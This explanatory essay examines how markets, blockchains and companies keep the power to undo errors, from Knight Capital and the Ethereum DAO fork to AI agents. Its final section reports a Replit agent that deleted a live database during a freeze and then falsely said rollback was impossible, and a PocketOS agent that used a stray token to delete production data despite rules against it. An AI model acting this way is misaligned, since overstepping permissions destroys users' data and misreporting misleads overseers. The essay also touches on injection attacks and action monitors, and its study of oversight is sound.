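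4. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, the first day of the programme, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
5. The market opened at 9:30 a.m. Seven servers worked correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders to exchanges after it had filled the customers' orders.

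In about 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into four million trades in 154 stocks, or nearly 1,500 trades a second. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold short about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. If the loss had built up evenly, each minute's delay in stopping the router would have cost about $10 million.

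Knight's staff could have disconnected the router at any time. Senior employees noticed large positions building up when the market opened, but they could not quickly tell where the positions came from. The account that held them had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not stop any orders. The monitoring software did not display the limits or send alerts, and it lagged when trading was heavy.

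Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

Knight already had an automatic shutdown for some strategies of one of its trading groups, so such a device was evidently compatible with its business. The firm did not give up its stop button to go faster. It had also had a warning in October 2011, when staff accidentally left test data in a live system and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that fault without asking whether its other systems needed better controls. The SEC blamed missing checks, not haste, though rivalry with the New York Stock Exchange may have added pressure to be ready on the first day.

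Knight had to keep most of the trades. Valetkevitch and Mikolajczak reported that day, in *Error by Knight Capital rips through US stock market*, that the New York Stock Exchange had cancelled trades in only six stocks. The 30 percent threshold for large events probably explains the small number. Schapiro refused to go beyond the rules. According to Financial Planning's *Schapiro*, she told an industry meeting that "there was not a good reason to socialize the losses" from Knight's technology mistakes.

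Knight's shareholders lost 70 percent of their stake, a group of other firms rescued the company, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Cancelling all the trades would have helped Knight, but it would have taken shares and money from thousands of people who had traded in good faith. Brokers would also have learned that exchanges might rescue them from their own errors, and buyers would have learned that the thresholds were negotiable.

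### Safeguards that apply to every firm

A safeguard that only one competitor adopts may drive business to the others. In May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange briefly switched any share whose price moved too far from automatic to manual trading, while other exchanges kept trading automatically. Some observers told the SEC that orders went elsewhere, which left the market with fewer buyers, while others thought the pause had attracted buyers. Schapiro left the question open in her testimony.

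The futures market provided evidence that a pause can work. The Chicago exchange's software automatically halted trading in the main share index contract for every trader at once. The halt lasted five seconds, according to Themis Trading. Regulators concluded that such a pause gives people time to reconsider and algorithms time to reset.

From June 2010 the SEC required all American exchanges to pause trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2012 it approved a replacement called limit up-limit down, which it made permanent in 2019. Exchanges now block trades priced outside a band around the recent average price, usually 5 percent either way for large companies during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

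A market-wide halt stops all American share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent from the previous day's close before 3:25 p.m. It took effect four times in March 2020. No such halt occurred in May 2010 because the threshold then was higher than the Dow Jones's 9.16 percent fall.

The bands have also reduced the need to cancel trades. Under rules that the SEC approved in 2022, a trade inside an active band generally stands. Exchanges can still cancel mistaken trades in some cases, such as when the band itself was wrong. The bands answer much of the objection about uncertainty, because a buyer knows the limits before trading and most of the extreme trades that exchanges would once have cancelled no longer happen.

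Brokers must also check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC's market access rule, adopted in November 2010, requires automated controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that appear mistaken or duplicated. A broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. A computer can compare an order with a limit far faster than a person can read it. Any delay affects every firm, so complying puts a broker at little disadvantage to its rivals.

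The market access rule was already in force when Knight's router failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and judged them adequate without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The trading halts worked better that day. CMS's *SEC* (2012) reproduces a statement in which Schapiro credited them with limiting the damage. Exchanges applied the halts themselves, whereas the market access rule relied on each broker to build its own controls. The industry later proposed "kill switches" that would let an exchange cut off a malfunctioning firm.

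Share trading supports the early steps of the erosion argument. Faster firms won the races, slower ones had to keep up or drop out, and people stopped approving individual orders. But people kept the power to halt the market and reverse some trades, because the same rules applied to every competitor.

Such rules are unusually easy to apply to shares. American trades pass through venues that one regulator supervises, and the exchanges keep a record of every order. Money and shares also change hands after the trade, usually on the next business day, so an exchange can cancel the trade before then. A blockchain transfer has no such delay, and no exchange has the authority to cancel it.

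## Ethereum's reversal of a theft and the chain that refused it

A blockchain is a record of who owns what, with identical copies kept on many computers. New transactions join it in batches called blocks. Each block refers to the one before, so anyone who altered an old entry would have to redo every later block and get the other computers to accept the result. In 2016 the main blockchains relied on miners, who competed to solve a computational puzzle for the right to add the next block and earn new coins. If two versions of the record exist, participants follow the one that took the most computing work to produce.

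Ethereum, a blockchain that opened in 2015, also runs programs called smart contracts, which can hold its currency, ether, and pay it out under fixed rules. In *Stick a fork in it*, Kiffer, Levin and Mislove give the example of a contract that pays another user when a condition is met. The trust advantage here is that the recipient can be sure the payer will not back out, without knowing the payer or relying on a court.

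Making payments irreversible mainly helps the person who receives the money. Suppose a merchant charges $100 for goods that cost $97. If buyers reverse 3 percent of payments after the goods have left, the merchant's profit is gone. A final payment removes that risk, but a buyer whose goods never arrive can't get the money back. A smart contract can protect both sides if it controls both things they are exchanging, because it can carry out both transfers or neither. It cannot check whether a parcel has arrived, and it will execute any errors in its own code.

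### The DAO theft

The DAO, short for decentralised autonomous organisation, was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. It opened in April 2016 and collected about 11.5 million ether, nearly 14 percent of all ether in existence. Investors received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. They could leave by "splitting" from the fund and moving their share into a new, smaller one.

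On 17 June an attacker found a way to collect the same share many times. Buterin (2016), in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re*, a warning that Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin posted that day, called it a recursive calling vulnerability. It worked like this:

1. The attacker's contract asked to split from the fund.
2. The DAO paid out the attacker's share before reducing the attacker's balance.
3. The payment triggered code in the attacker's contract, which asked for the split again.
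4. The balance was still unchanged, so The DAO paid again.

The attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million. Programmers had publicly discussed this kind of flaw eight days before the theft, and by 14 June fixes were waiting for the members' approval. Nobody had the authority to pause the fund in the meantime.

The stolen ether had gone into a new fund whose rules prevented withdrawals for about 27 days. Buterin first proposed freezing it there by having miners reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its offshoots. The Ethereum Foundation (2016), the non-profit that supports Ethereum's development, released software for this a week later. It acknowledged that the freeze would also trap investors who had split off legitimately, until a further update released them. CriptoNoticias reports that the code for the freeze opened a new way to attack Ethereum.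 Miners would have had to run a forbidden transaction before rejecting it, and would have earned no fee, so an attacker could have kept them busy without paying a fee.

Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood was draining The DAO's remaining ether to keep it safe. Fortune (2016) described this as stealing the money back and said it was only partly successful.

The remaining option was a hard fork, which *Blockchain Technology Overview* (2019) defines as a change to a blockchain's software that is incompatible with the old version. If some people reject the change, the blockchain splits in two, and everyone who had coins before the split has them on both chains.

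In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) explained how the fork would return the money. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether held by The DAO and its offshoots into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. The theft would remain in the record, followed by a transfer that the account holders had not authorised. Nobody else's payments had to change, because the stolen ether was still where the thief had put it, so the fork was not the "full rollback" that Fortune called it.

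Jeffrey Wilcke, who led work on Geth, a widely used version of Ethereum's software, thought no decision was the right one. A vote weighted by ether holdings would decide whether Geth adopted the fork by default, and each operator could still choose the other option. The owners of only 5.5 percent of all ether voted. Supporters of the fork held 87 percent of that ether, and about a quarter of their share was at a single address. *Blockchain Technology Overview* reports that a clear majority of users agreed to the fork, but the vote cannot show that, because those supporters held less than 5 percent of all ether.

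Miners' actions are better evidence of support. The fork took effect on 20 July, 33 days after the theft, and roughly 85 percent of miners followed it (Buterin, 2016, *Hard Fork Completed*). CoinDesk (2016) reported that investors had withdrawn about 43 percent of the money within hours.

### Two chains with the same past

Some people kept running the original software, and their chain became Ethereum Classic. The attacker kept the stolen coins on that chain. Its supporters wrote in a declaration of independence that the blockchain "represents absolute truth" and promised to defend its immutability.

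The split is close to a natural experiment. Both chains had the same history, owners and software until Ethereum reversed the theft and Ethereum Classic did not. If people valued irreversibility above all, we would expect them to have moved to Classic.

Kiffer and colleagues found that Ethereum Classic lost about 90 percent of its computers almost immediately. It was designed to produce a block every 14 seconds, but at the worst point a block took more than 1,200 seconds because the mining puzzle was too hard for the few miners who remained. The puzzle's difficulty took nearly two days to adjust. Over the next two weeks, some miners seem to have switched back to Classic.

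The table compares the chains in the first nine months and in 2026.

| | First nine months | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one ether compared with one Classic coin | About 10 times | About 307 times |
| Daily transactions on Ethereum compared with Classic | About 2.5 times, rising to 5 | More than 100 times, using Ethereum's volume in 2025 |

Kiffer and colleagues found that the same amount of computation earned miners almost the same number of dollars on either chain. At first, Ethereum's mining puzzle was roughly ten times as hard as the other chain's, so its coin must have been worth roughly ten times as much.

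On 17 November 2026, The Motley Fool's *Ethereum (CRYPTO: ETH) Share Price and News* put the value of all ether at about $221 billion, while its page on Ethereum Classic listed about $936 million for Classic. People use Classic even less than its market value suggests. Four days later, the data site DefiLlama showed $85,295 in Classic's financial contracts, 9,741 transactions in a day, and $5.47 in fees. Ethereum's financial contracts held tens of billions of dollars in 2025.

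Classic's developers have mostly adopted features that Ethereum's developers built first. They added the features of Ethereum's October 2017 upgrade in September 2019 and those of its April 2023 upgrade in February 2024. Ethereum had two more major upgrades in 2025.

### Did the reversal make the difference?

Besides reversing the theft, the forked chain kept the Ethereum name and its best-known developers, who had lobbied for the fork. Six days after the split, Buterin (2016) announced in *Onward from the Hard Fork* that the Foundation would devote its resources to the forked chain. He said the Foundation was following the vote and the choices of people who built on Ethereum, but those people may also have expected it to support the fork. The largest mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings, moved to the forked chain at once.

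Network effects probably explain much of Ethereum's later lead. People prefer the chain that already has other users, lenders and programs, so an early lead tends to grow. The price ratio rose from about 10 to about 307 over ten years, and the July 2016 decision is unlikely to have caused all of that rise. Kiffer and colleagues suggest that publicity about large organisations backing Ethereum brought in speculators in March 2017, when its lead in transactions widened.

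Their data also allow a rough test of the trust advantage. A promise that nobody can alter should matter more for a smart contract than for a simple payment, so if Classic had this advantage, contracts should have made up a larger share of its activity than of Ethereum's. The shares were similar for most of the nine months.

Classic's later price surge had little to do with irreversibility either. Fortune (2022) reported that the price of its coin tripled in two weeks that July, as Ethereum prepared to stop using miners. The rise accelerated after Buterin encouraged people who preferred mining to consider Classic.

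Classic's small size also made its payments easier to reverse. Someone who controls most of a chain's mining power can pay an exchange, withdraw other coins in return, and then publish a longer version of the record without the payment. The other computers on the network accept the longer version because it took more computing work. Attackers did this to Classic in January 2019, spending about $1.1 million twice, and again in August 2020, when exchanges lost more than $7 million.

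The split therefore shows only that one public reversal did not drive most people away, even when they could move to an otherwise identical chain that had refused it. It does not show that reversing the theft made Ethereum more successful. Users still could not expect refunds on Ethereum, however. In November 2017 a user accidentally destroyed code that many digital wallets shared, locking up more than 500,000 ether. The following year, ether holders voted against a proposal to release it, by 55 percent to 39.

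The Block's *Here's how Ethereum's governance was reshaped after The DAO attack* argues that the fork helped establish Ethereum's "social layer", the people who decide what its rules should be. Ethereum Classic has a social layer too, and its users have changed the mining software and capped the supply of coins. They could also agree to change balances. The technology alone does not prevent this, so Classic's commitment to irreversibility depends on its users refusing to do it.

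### Bybit and Cetus

In February 2025 thieves stole about 400,000 ether, worth nearly $1.5 billion, from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with the web page where Bybit's staff approved transfers, so the staff unknowingly signed away control of a wallet. The FBI blamed North Korea. Arthur Hayes, a co-founder of another exchange, asked Buterin to roll Ethereum back.

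Tim Beiko, who coordinates Ethereum's developers, explained why the DAO fork was a poor precedent for reversing the Bybit theft. The DAO's ether had been stuck for a month, whereas the Bybit thieves could move theirs immediately. Undoing the theft would also have undone other people's transactions, including trades in which one side had paid dollars or delivered goods outside Ethereum. The cancelled share trades of 2010 raised the same problem on a smaller scale.

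The refusal left the thieves with nearly all the money. Bybit's chief executive reported that other firms had frozen only about 4 percent of it by April. Bybit borrowed enough ether to cover its customers' balances, so the exchange bore the loss. A smaller firm might have failed and passed the loss to its customers.

Three months later, the people running a newer blockchain called Sui made the opposite choice. A thief exploited an arithmetic error in Cetus, Sui's largest trading service, and took about $223 million. Instead of miners, Sui has validators, who put up coins as a deposit and add blocks. Within hours, the validators, who numbered just over a hundred, stopped processing transactions from the thief's addresses, which trapped about $162 million. The thief had already moved most of the rest to Ethereum.

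The validators and the people who had deposited coins with them then voted on whether to recover the frozen money. Voters with 90.9 percent of the voting power supported the plan, and an update moved the money without the thief's signature. Cetus used this money, its own reserves and a loan from the Sui Foundation to repay most of what its users had lost.

The downside was that Sui's users learned how few people need to agree to freeze an account. The validators had acted before anyone voted. A government could ask them to freeze a political opponent's account, and they could no longer reply that it was impossible.

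In both the DAO and Cetus cases, people recovered money that had stayed in place. By the time anyone could have agreed to reverse the Bybit theft, doing so would have harmed many people who had nothing to do with it. A blockchain's users' approval of reversals in principle may therefore matter less than whether something holds the money in place while they decide.

### Payments with a refund period

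A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar. The largest issuers, Tether and Circle, can already freeze tokens at a given address. In September 2025 Heath Tarbert, Circle's president, told the Financial Times that the company was considering whether payments could be reversible in cases of fraud.

Circle's researchers had published one design that April, in which a smart contract holds a payment for a fixed period. During that period, an arbiter can refund the buyer but cannot send the money to anyone else. Kaili Wang, Qinchen Wang and Dan Boneh of Stanford University had proposed a broader system in 2022. A theft victim would ask a panel of judges to freeze the stolen tokens within a short period, and the judges would later decide who should have them.

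Either design would make buyers safer but leave sellers worse off. The merchant in the earlier example would have to wait for the money or accept some risk of a wrongful refund, and would lose money overall if more than 3 percent of payments were wrongly refunded. Someone must also pay the judges and make sure that nobody bribes them. Under the Stanford proposal, a thief may exchange the tokens before the judges act, so the judges would have to trace the money through accounts whose owners may be innocent. A seller could avoid these problems by insisting on final payment, and a buyer worried about being unable to recover a payment could refuse those terms. If both kinds of payment are available, customers can choose between them, so neither has to replace the other.

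### Promises that AI agents cannot take back

In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) proposed studying blockchains as a way for AI agents to make binding promises to each other. Several of the researchers worked for the Ethereum Foundation or for blockchain companies.

Suppose one company's agent wants to buy a file from another's. The buyer's agent puts $1,000 into a smart contract that will pay for a file with a particular digital fingerprint. The seller's agent can read the contract and check that the money is there without understanding the buyer's AI model. This avoids the difficulty Leskelä raised of judging whether an opaque system will keep its word.

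A smart contract could also hold the $5,000 that Schelling's house buyer staked on not raising his offer, which would leave no third party for the seller to pay off. But the contract could react only to payments on the blockchain, so the buyer could still pay the extra in cash.

Sun and colleagues describe similar limits. A contract may receive false information and then carry out the wrong action as promised. The producer of the next block can also read pending transactions and insert others around them. If an agent offers to pay up to $105 for a token that costs $100, the producer can buy the token first and sell it to the agent for $105.

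Proving which AI model an agent is running is harder still. In 2023, cryptographic proofs could cover a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made it run 10 to 20 times more slowly. Monitoring agents and fining those that cheat takes less computation. If an agent deposits $1 million and has a 90 percent chance of losing it when it cheats, the deposit deters only cheating that would gain less than $900,000. Sun and colleagues cite an incident in which someone exploited this kind of imbalance and caused a $20 million loss.

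They also expect agents to compete to commit first. In earlier experiments, an agent that learned to propose contracts kept nearly all the gains from cooperation. An agent might also flood a network with messages so that its rivals' commitments arrive too late. Easier commitment could therefore produce the race that Hammond and colleagues feared.

Sun and colleagues called for tests with real money at stake. Since then, companies have mostly built tools for ordinary transactions. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets an agent include a stablecoin payment in its request to a web service. Payment is final, so the seller need not worry about later refund claims. That August, Davide Crapis, one of Sun's co-authors, and three others proposed ERC-8004, a standard for public registers where agents can list their identity and others can record how well those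 agents performed. In September Google announced a payment protocol that uses signed records to show what a person authorised an agent to buy.

Cryptographic proofs have also improved. In 2024 Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang reported generating a proof for a run of a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes, which is still too slow for most negotiations. Such a proof shows which model produced an answer, but not whether the model's owner can switch it off or replace it before the next answer.

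Developers can give an agent a wallet with a spending limit and a key that the owner can cancel. The agent's payments are still final, but the owner can stop it from making more. A seller can therefore get irreversible payments without the owner giving up control of the agent.

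## AI agents that change company systems

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it take actions such as running code, editing files or sending messages. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million actions by agents running on the company's Claude models and found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of them.

A company can often reverse an agent's mistake in the company's own files or databases without asking anyone, whereas a trader needs an exchange to cancel a trade. But the company must keep backups, and it may want people to approve some actions beforehand. If rivals save a lot of time and money by doing neither, companies could lose the ability to undo mistakes through ordinary cost-cutting. The rivals' advantage would come from speed, not from making anyone back down.

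### Which actions can a company undo?

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, classify agents' actions by what it takes to reverse them. Apart from actions that change nothing, such as reading a file, there are three kinds:

- Restorable: an agent edits a file, and the company still has the old version. Someone can put it back exactly as it was.
- Compensable: an agent e-mails the wrong price to a customer. Nobody can unsend the message, but the company can send a correction and perhaps honour the lower price.
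- Final: an agent deletes the only copy of a customer database. Nobody can bring it back.

Whether an action can be undone depends partly on how the company has prepared. A company can restore a deleted database if it has a recent backup, but it can't reverse a file edit if nobody saved the old version. Preparation can be cheap. If storage costs 10 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping a deleted 100-gigabyte database for another 48 hours costs about 67 cents.

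In the preprint *Can You Undo It?* (November 2026), Waghmare and Sufi apply a finer scale to 536 tools on 20 servers. These servers are programs that connect AI systems to services such as databases, payment systems and web browsers.

| Class | What recovery takes | Number of tools |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing, because nothing changed | 333 |
| Restorable | Putting back a saved earlier state | 31 |
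| Compensable | A further action with an acceptable result and a limited, known cost | 18 |
| Hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recover what was lost or make up for it | 115 |

Waghmare and Sufi count an action as restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, whoever is responsible already has the access needed to restore that state, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Publishing a confidential document is therefore irreversible even if the company can take it down, because people may already have read it.

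About a fifth of the tools are in the irreversible class, but agents seem to use such tools rarely. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions it examined were irreversible. At that rate, agents that take 10,000 actions a day at a company would still take 80 irreversible ones.

The 0.8 percent figure is uncertain because Claude classified the actions and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from checking the underlying data by hand. The researchers also looked at each action separately, so they could have missed harm that builds up over several harmless-looking steps. Definitions of an irreversible action also differ. Anthropic gives an e-mail to a customer as an example, whereas Zhai and colleagues treat a sent e-mail as compensable.

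Tools are also hard to label consistently. Sufi, one of the preprint's two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148, mostly by approving ratings that an AI system had proposed. Only 75 of his ratings matched the original labels, and 67 were more serious. His review was therefore not an independent test, but a company that relied on such labels to decide what its agents may do alone could easily misjudge some tools.

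Even with a correct label, undoing an agent's action can erase someone else's later work. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, an agent edited a file and someone else later changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy removed both changes. A method that compared the versions could keep the later change, but it left the decision to a person if both edits were on the same line. Similarly, in a database, deleting a table that the agent had created also deleted a row that someone had since added.

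Recovery could also depend on details that few users would think to check. When Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab containing unsaved text, the text came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in a rich-text editor was lost in all three. They conclude that an undo command is not a good enough reason to let an agent act alone.

### Two deleted databases

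In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent builds software from instructions in plain language. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly reported that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin recovered the data himself, and LatestLY (2025) reproduces his post announcing that "the rollback did work". He could still undo the deletion, but he might never have tried if he had believed the agent.

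Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said that Replit already had backups with a one-click restore, and that it was starting to separate developers' test databases from live ones (The Stack, 2025). Replit also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

Developers of new Replit apps now have to move database changes from the test version to the live one by hand, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. For most apps, Replit's agent can read live data only through a copy it cannot change, according to the company's help pages. Replit also automatically saves snapshots of a project, including any connected databases, that users can return to, as described in its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.

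A more damaging incident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings and payments. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote about it before he knew whether he would get the data back. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence of events:

1. An agent was doing a routine task in a test copy of PocketOS's systems. It ran in Cursor, a coding program, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model.
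2. The agent came across login details that did not match, and tried to solve the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. It found a Railway access token, which works like a password for programs, in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it also allowed deletions.
4. The agent sent a single delete command, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.
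5. The volume contained the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could use was three months old. The next morning, customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and e-mails.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that Railway eventually recovered the missing data, apparently in full, and that Crane announced this on 27 April. The deletion was therefore reversible, but more than 30 hours after it happened Railway still could not tell Crane whether he would get the data back. By then the rental firms had already had a difficult Saturday, and restoring the data could not undo that disruption.

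Abdelwahab presents Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Anyone who deleted a volume on Railway's website already had 48 hours to change their mind, but the agent had used an older route, designed for automated scripts, that had no such delay. Railway has now added the delay to that route and also delays the deletion of backups.

Crane had complained that Railway's tokens gave access to everything. Abdelwahab said that customers could create narrower ones, but that Railway had not made this option obvious and planned to look at the issue again.

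In both cases the vendor added ways to undo the agent's actions. Replit also limited the damage its agent could do. Another company has taken that approach further by removing the command that resets a database from version 8 of Prisma, its tool for working with databases. Madden (2026) announced the change in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*.

Neither Replit nor Railway had given up rollback to get ahead of its competitors. The missing delay at Railway seems to have been an oversight from a time when people wrote the scripts. After the deletion, Railway had a competitive reason to add the delay, because Crane was publicly urging other customers to reconsider using Railway. But vendors facing such publicity have more reason than most to improve their safeguards, so these two cases may not be typical.

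Both agents also had written instructions that should have prevented the deletions. Lemkin had ordered a freeze, and PocketOS's agent had rules against destructive commands. Such instructions don't give people a veto, because an agent can disregard them. Crane argued that the controls must be in the systems an agent uses, such as in the permissions attached to a token, so that they work whether or not the agent follows its instructions.

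### What human checks cost

A person who read each request carefully would probably have stopped both deletions, but having people check every action would be expensive. If a company's agents take 1,000 actions and each takes five minutes to check, checking them all takes about 83 hours, or two weeks of full-time work. If only 10 of those actions are final, checking just those takes 50 minutes.

A check must also prevent enough harm to justify its cost. Suppose each check costs $5 and prevents one error in every 1,000 actions. The company then spends $5,000 to prevent one error, so checking is worthwhile only if an error costs more than that. If someone can reverse the error with $200 of work, each check saves an average of 20 cents.

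The company may not bear the whole loss. If it bears a fifth, checking saves it money only when an error costs more than $25,000 in total. If an error costs $10,000, the company would spend $5,000 on checks to save itself $2,000. It would be better off financially if it stopped checking, even though its customers would lose the other $8,000. At PocketOS, the rental firms and the people waiting for their cars bore part of the cost. Contracts or liability laws that make a company pay for such losses would give it a stronger reason to keep the checks.

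Checking only final actions also requires identifying them correctly. If the company wrongly marks 40 harmless actions as final, it wastes another three hours and 20 minutes. If it misses one of the 10 that are final, nobody checks that action. The second mistake can do far more harm, so it makes sense to be cautious with unfamiliar tools. Waghmare and Sufi treat a tool as irreversible if they don't recognise it.

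They also used 2,158 recorded agent runs to estimate how often their system would interrupt people. They compared it with a simple rule that asks for approval whenever an agent is about to change something. Their system goes further, because once an agent has read data, the system treats any action that could send data to an unapproved destination as irreversible. In 1,209 runs without an attack, this added only nine approval requests.

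The nine added requests raised the total from 1,895 under the simple rule to 1,904, or about one request for every five actions. At five minutes each, the added requests would take 45 minutes, but all 1,904 would take almost 159 hours.

Other recorded runs contained malicious instructions meant to hijack the agent. In 29 of them, Waghmare and Sufi could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have required approval for all 29 actions, compared with 18 under the simple rule. The 11 extra cases all came from treating web page visits as a way for data to leak. Requiring approval only for high-severity actions would have reduced the approval requests in ordinary runs to 1,087, but would have covered only 9 of the 29 attacks.

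These results give little evidence of how much harm the system would prevent in a real company. All the recordings came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and no person decided whether to approve the requests. Waghmare and Sufi therefore could not tell how many attacks a human would have stopped, or what the agents would have done after a refusal. The preprint also evaluates a system that Waghmare himself developed.

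### Do people check carefully?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93 percent of its requests for permission. Anthropic warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Careful and careless reviewers can both have high approval rates, because most requests may be sensible. If only one request in 1,000 were a mistake, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of them, and someone who clicked "approve" without reading would approve all of them. If fatigue halves the number of mistakes reviewers catch, the cost of averting one error in the example above doubles to $10,000.

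Better agents may make this problem worse. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that it costs more to keep people vigilant as AI errors become rarer. Suppose a careful check takes $5 worth of effort, and a reviewer loses a bonus if an error gets through. The bonus must be at least $500 to make the effort worthwhile if one action in 100 is wrong, and at least $5,000 if one in 1,000 is wrong. The company must pay it every time a reviewer checks carefully. Paying reviewers only for the errors they catch would be much cheaper, provided the company can tell real catches from false alarms.

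Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may rationally rely on AI alone and accept occasional failures, even when a person and an AI system would do better together. This supports the worry that firms will drop human checks, though the reason is the cost of human attention, which applies even without competition.

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually. New users let the agent run without approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions do so in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work between the agent's starting and stopping), compared with 5 percent for people with about 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each step.

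Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. People were still involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions by customers' agents, though less often for difficult tasks (67 percent) than for the simplest ones (87 percent).

Watching an agent does not work for every action. A developer can stop an agent that is spending 20 minutes on the wrong approach, but could hardly have stopped a deletion that took nine seconds. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* stresses that people need to be in a position to intervene when it matters. When an action is fast and irreversible, they need to be able to intervene before the agent takes it.

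People must also understand what they are watching. Passi and Singh studied scientists who use coding agents in a computational biology laboratory in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). They argue that a pause button is useless unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. Knight Capital's staff had the same problem with their order router. But Passi and Singh accept that agents lose much of their practical value if users must review every action.

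Some companies now let another AI system check an agent's actions first. Cursor reports that its automatic review mode interrupts users in only about 7 percent of chats. A classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky, examines the actions that need judgement and blocks about 4 percent of them. After a block, the agent can often find a safer method without asking anyone. This saves time, but people can no longer veto a dangerous action that the classifier lets through.

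### When rollback makes a company faster

A company with good backups does not need to check every change in advance, so it may be faster than a rival that has given up the power to undo changes. In the earlier example of 1,000 actions that cost $5 each to check, a company without backups would have to treat every action as final and might spend up to $5,000 on checks. A company that can undo all but 10 of the actions would spend $50 checking those 10.

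A reckless rival could skip those 10 checks as well, but it would save only another $50 per 1,000 actions. If one final action in 1,000 is a serious mistake, the rival would make about one such mistake for every 100,000 actions, over which it would save $5,000. It would gain only if the mistake cost the rival less than that. Competition therefore puts much less pressure on a company to drop its last few checks than to give up checking every action.

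Software developers already let AI agents make changes that can be undone. In its automatic mode, Claude Code edits files inside a project without any check, because version control, software that records each saved change to a project, lets developers review the edits later. Developers used version control long before AI agents existed, and already having a way to undo mistakes made it easier to delegate work to the agents.

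Zhai and colleagues measured how much work rollback can save when a user changes their mind partway through a task. Suppose an agent is planning an event and has already booked a room when the user asks for a different date. The agent could start again, or it could go back to just before the first action that conflicts with the new request, cancel the booking and continue from there. In their experiments, an agent that rolled back did about as well as one that restarted, but the restarting agent wasted 14.6 times as many completed steps.

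The tasks were short simulations with 12 to 15 steps, so the saving could be larger or smaller in a real company. The experiments measured wasted steps, not time or money. They show how being able to undo actions can save work within a task, but they did not compare competing firms, so they don't show that companies with better rollback grow faster than their rivals.

People may also be more willing to delegate when they can see what they can undo. In *Task-State Governance*, Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) had 37 participants use both an ordinary chat interface and one that marked each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. The second interface also let them specify what the agent had to leave unchanged. Participants felt more able to recover from mistakes and trusted the agent more when they used the second interface.

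In an earlier experiment on pricing algorithms, people delegated more when they could override the algorithm, and the same may be true here. But Yang and colleagues kept the agent's performance the same in both interfaces, so the extra trust did not come from better results. Incorrect markings could make people overconfident.

In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works on agents that keep information from one task to the next. They found that researchers concentrate more on storing and retrieving information than on recovering from bad changes, and they call rollback "the rarest capability".

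### Effects outside the company

Rollback does not help much once an action has affected people or systems outside the company. Zhai and colleagues write that a better planner or a more capable model cannot unsend an e-mail or reverse a settled payment. They argue that the limit comes from the actions themselves, so the only way to make them easier to reverse is to change the tools or the order of the work.

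Restoring a company's own records can create new errors. When Crane restored his three-month-old backup, newer customers disappeared from PocketOS's database, but Stripe, the payment company, kept billing them. He expected sorting out the differences to take weeks. This mismatch would not have occurred if PocketOS had never sent information to anyone else.

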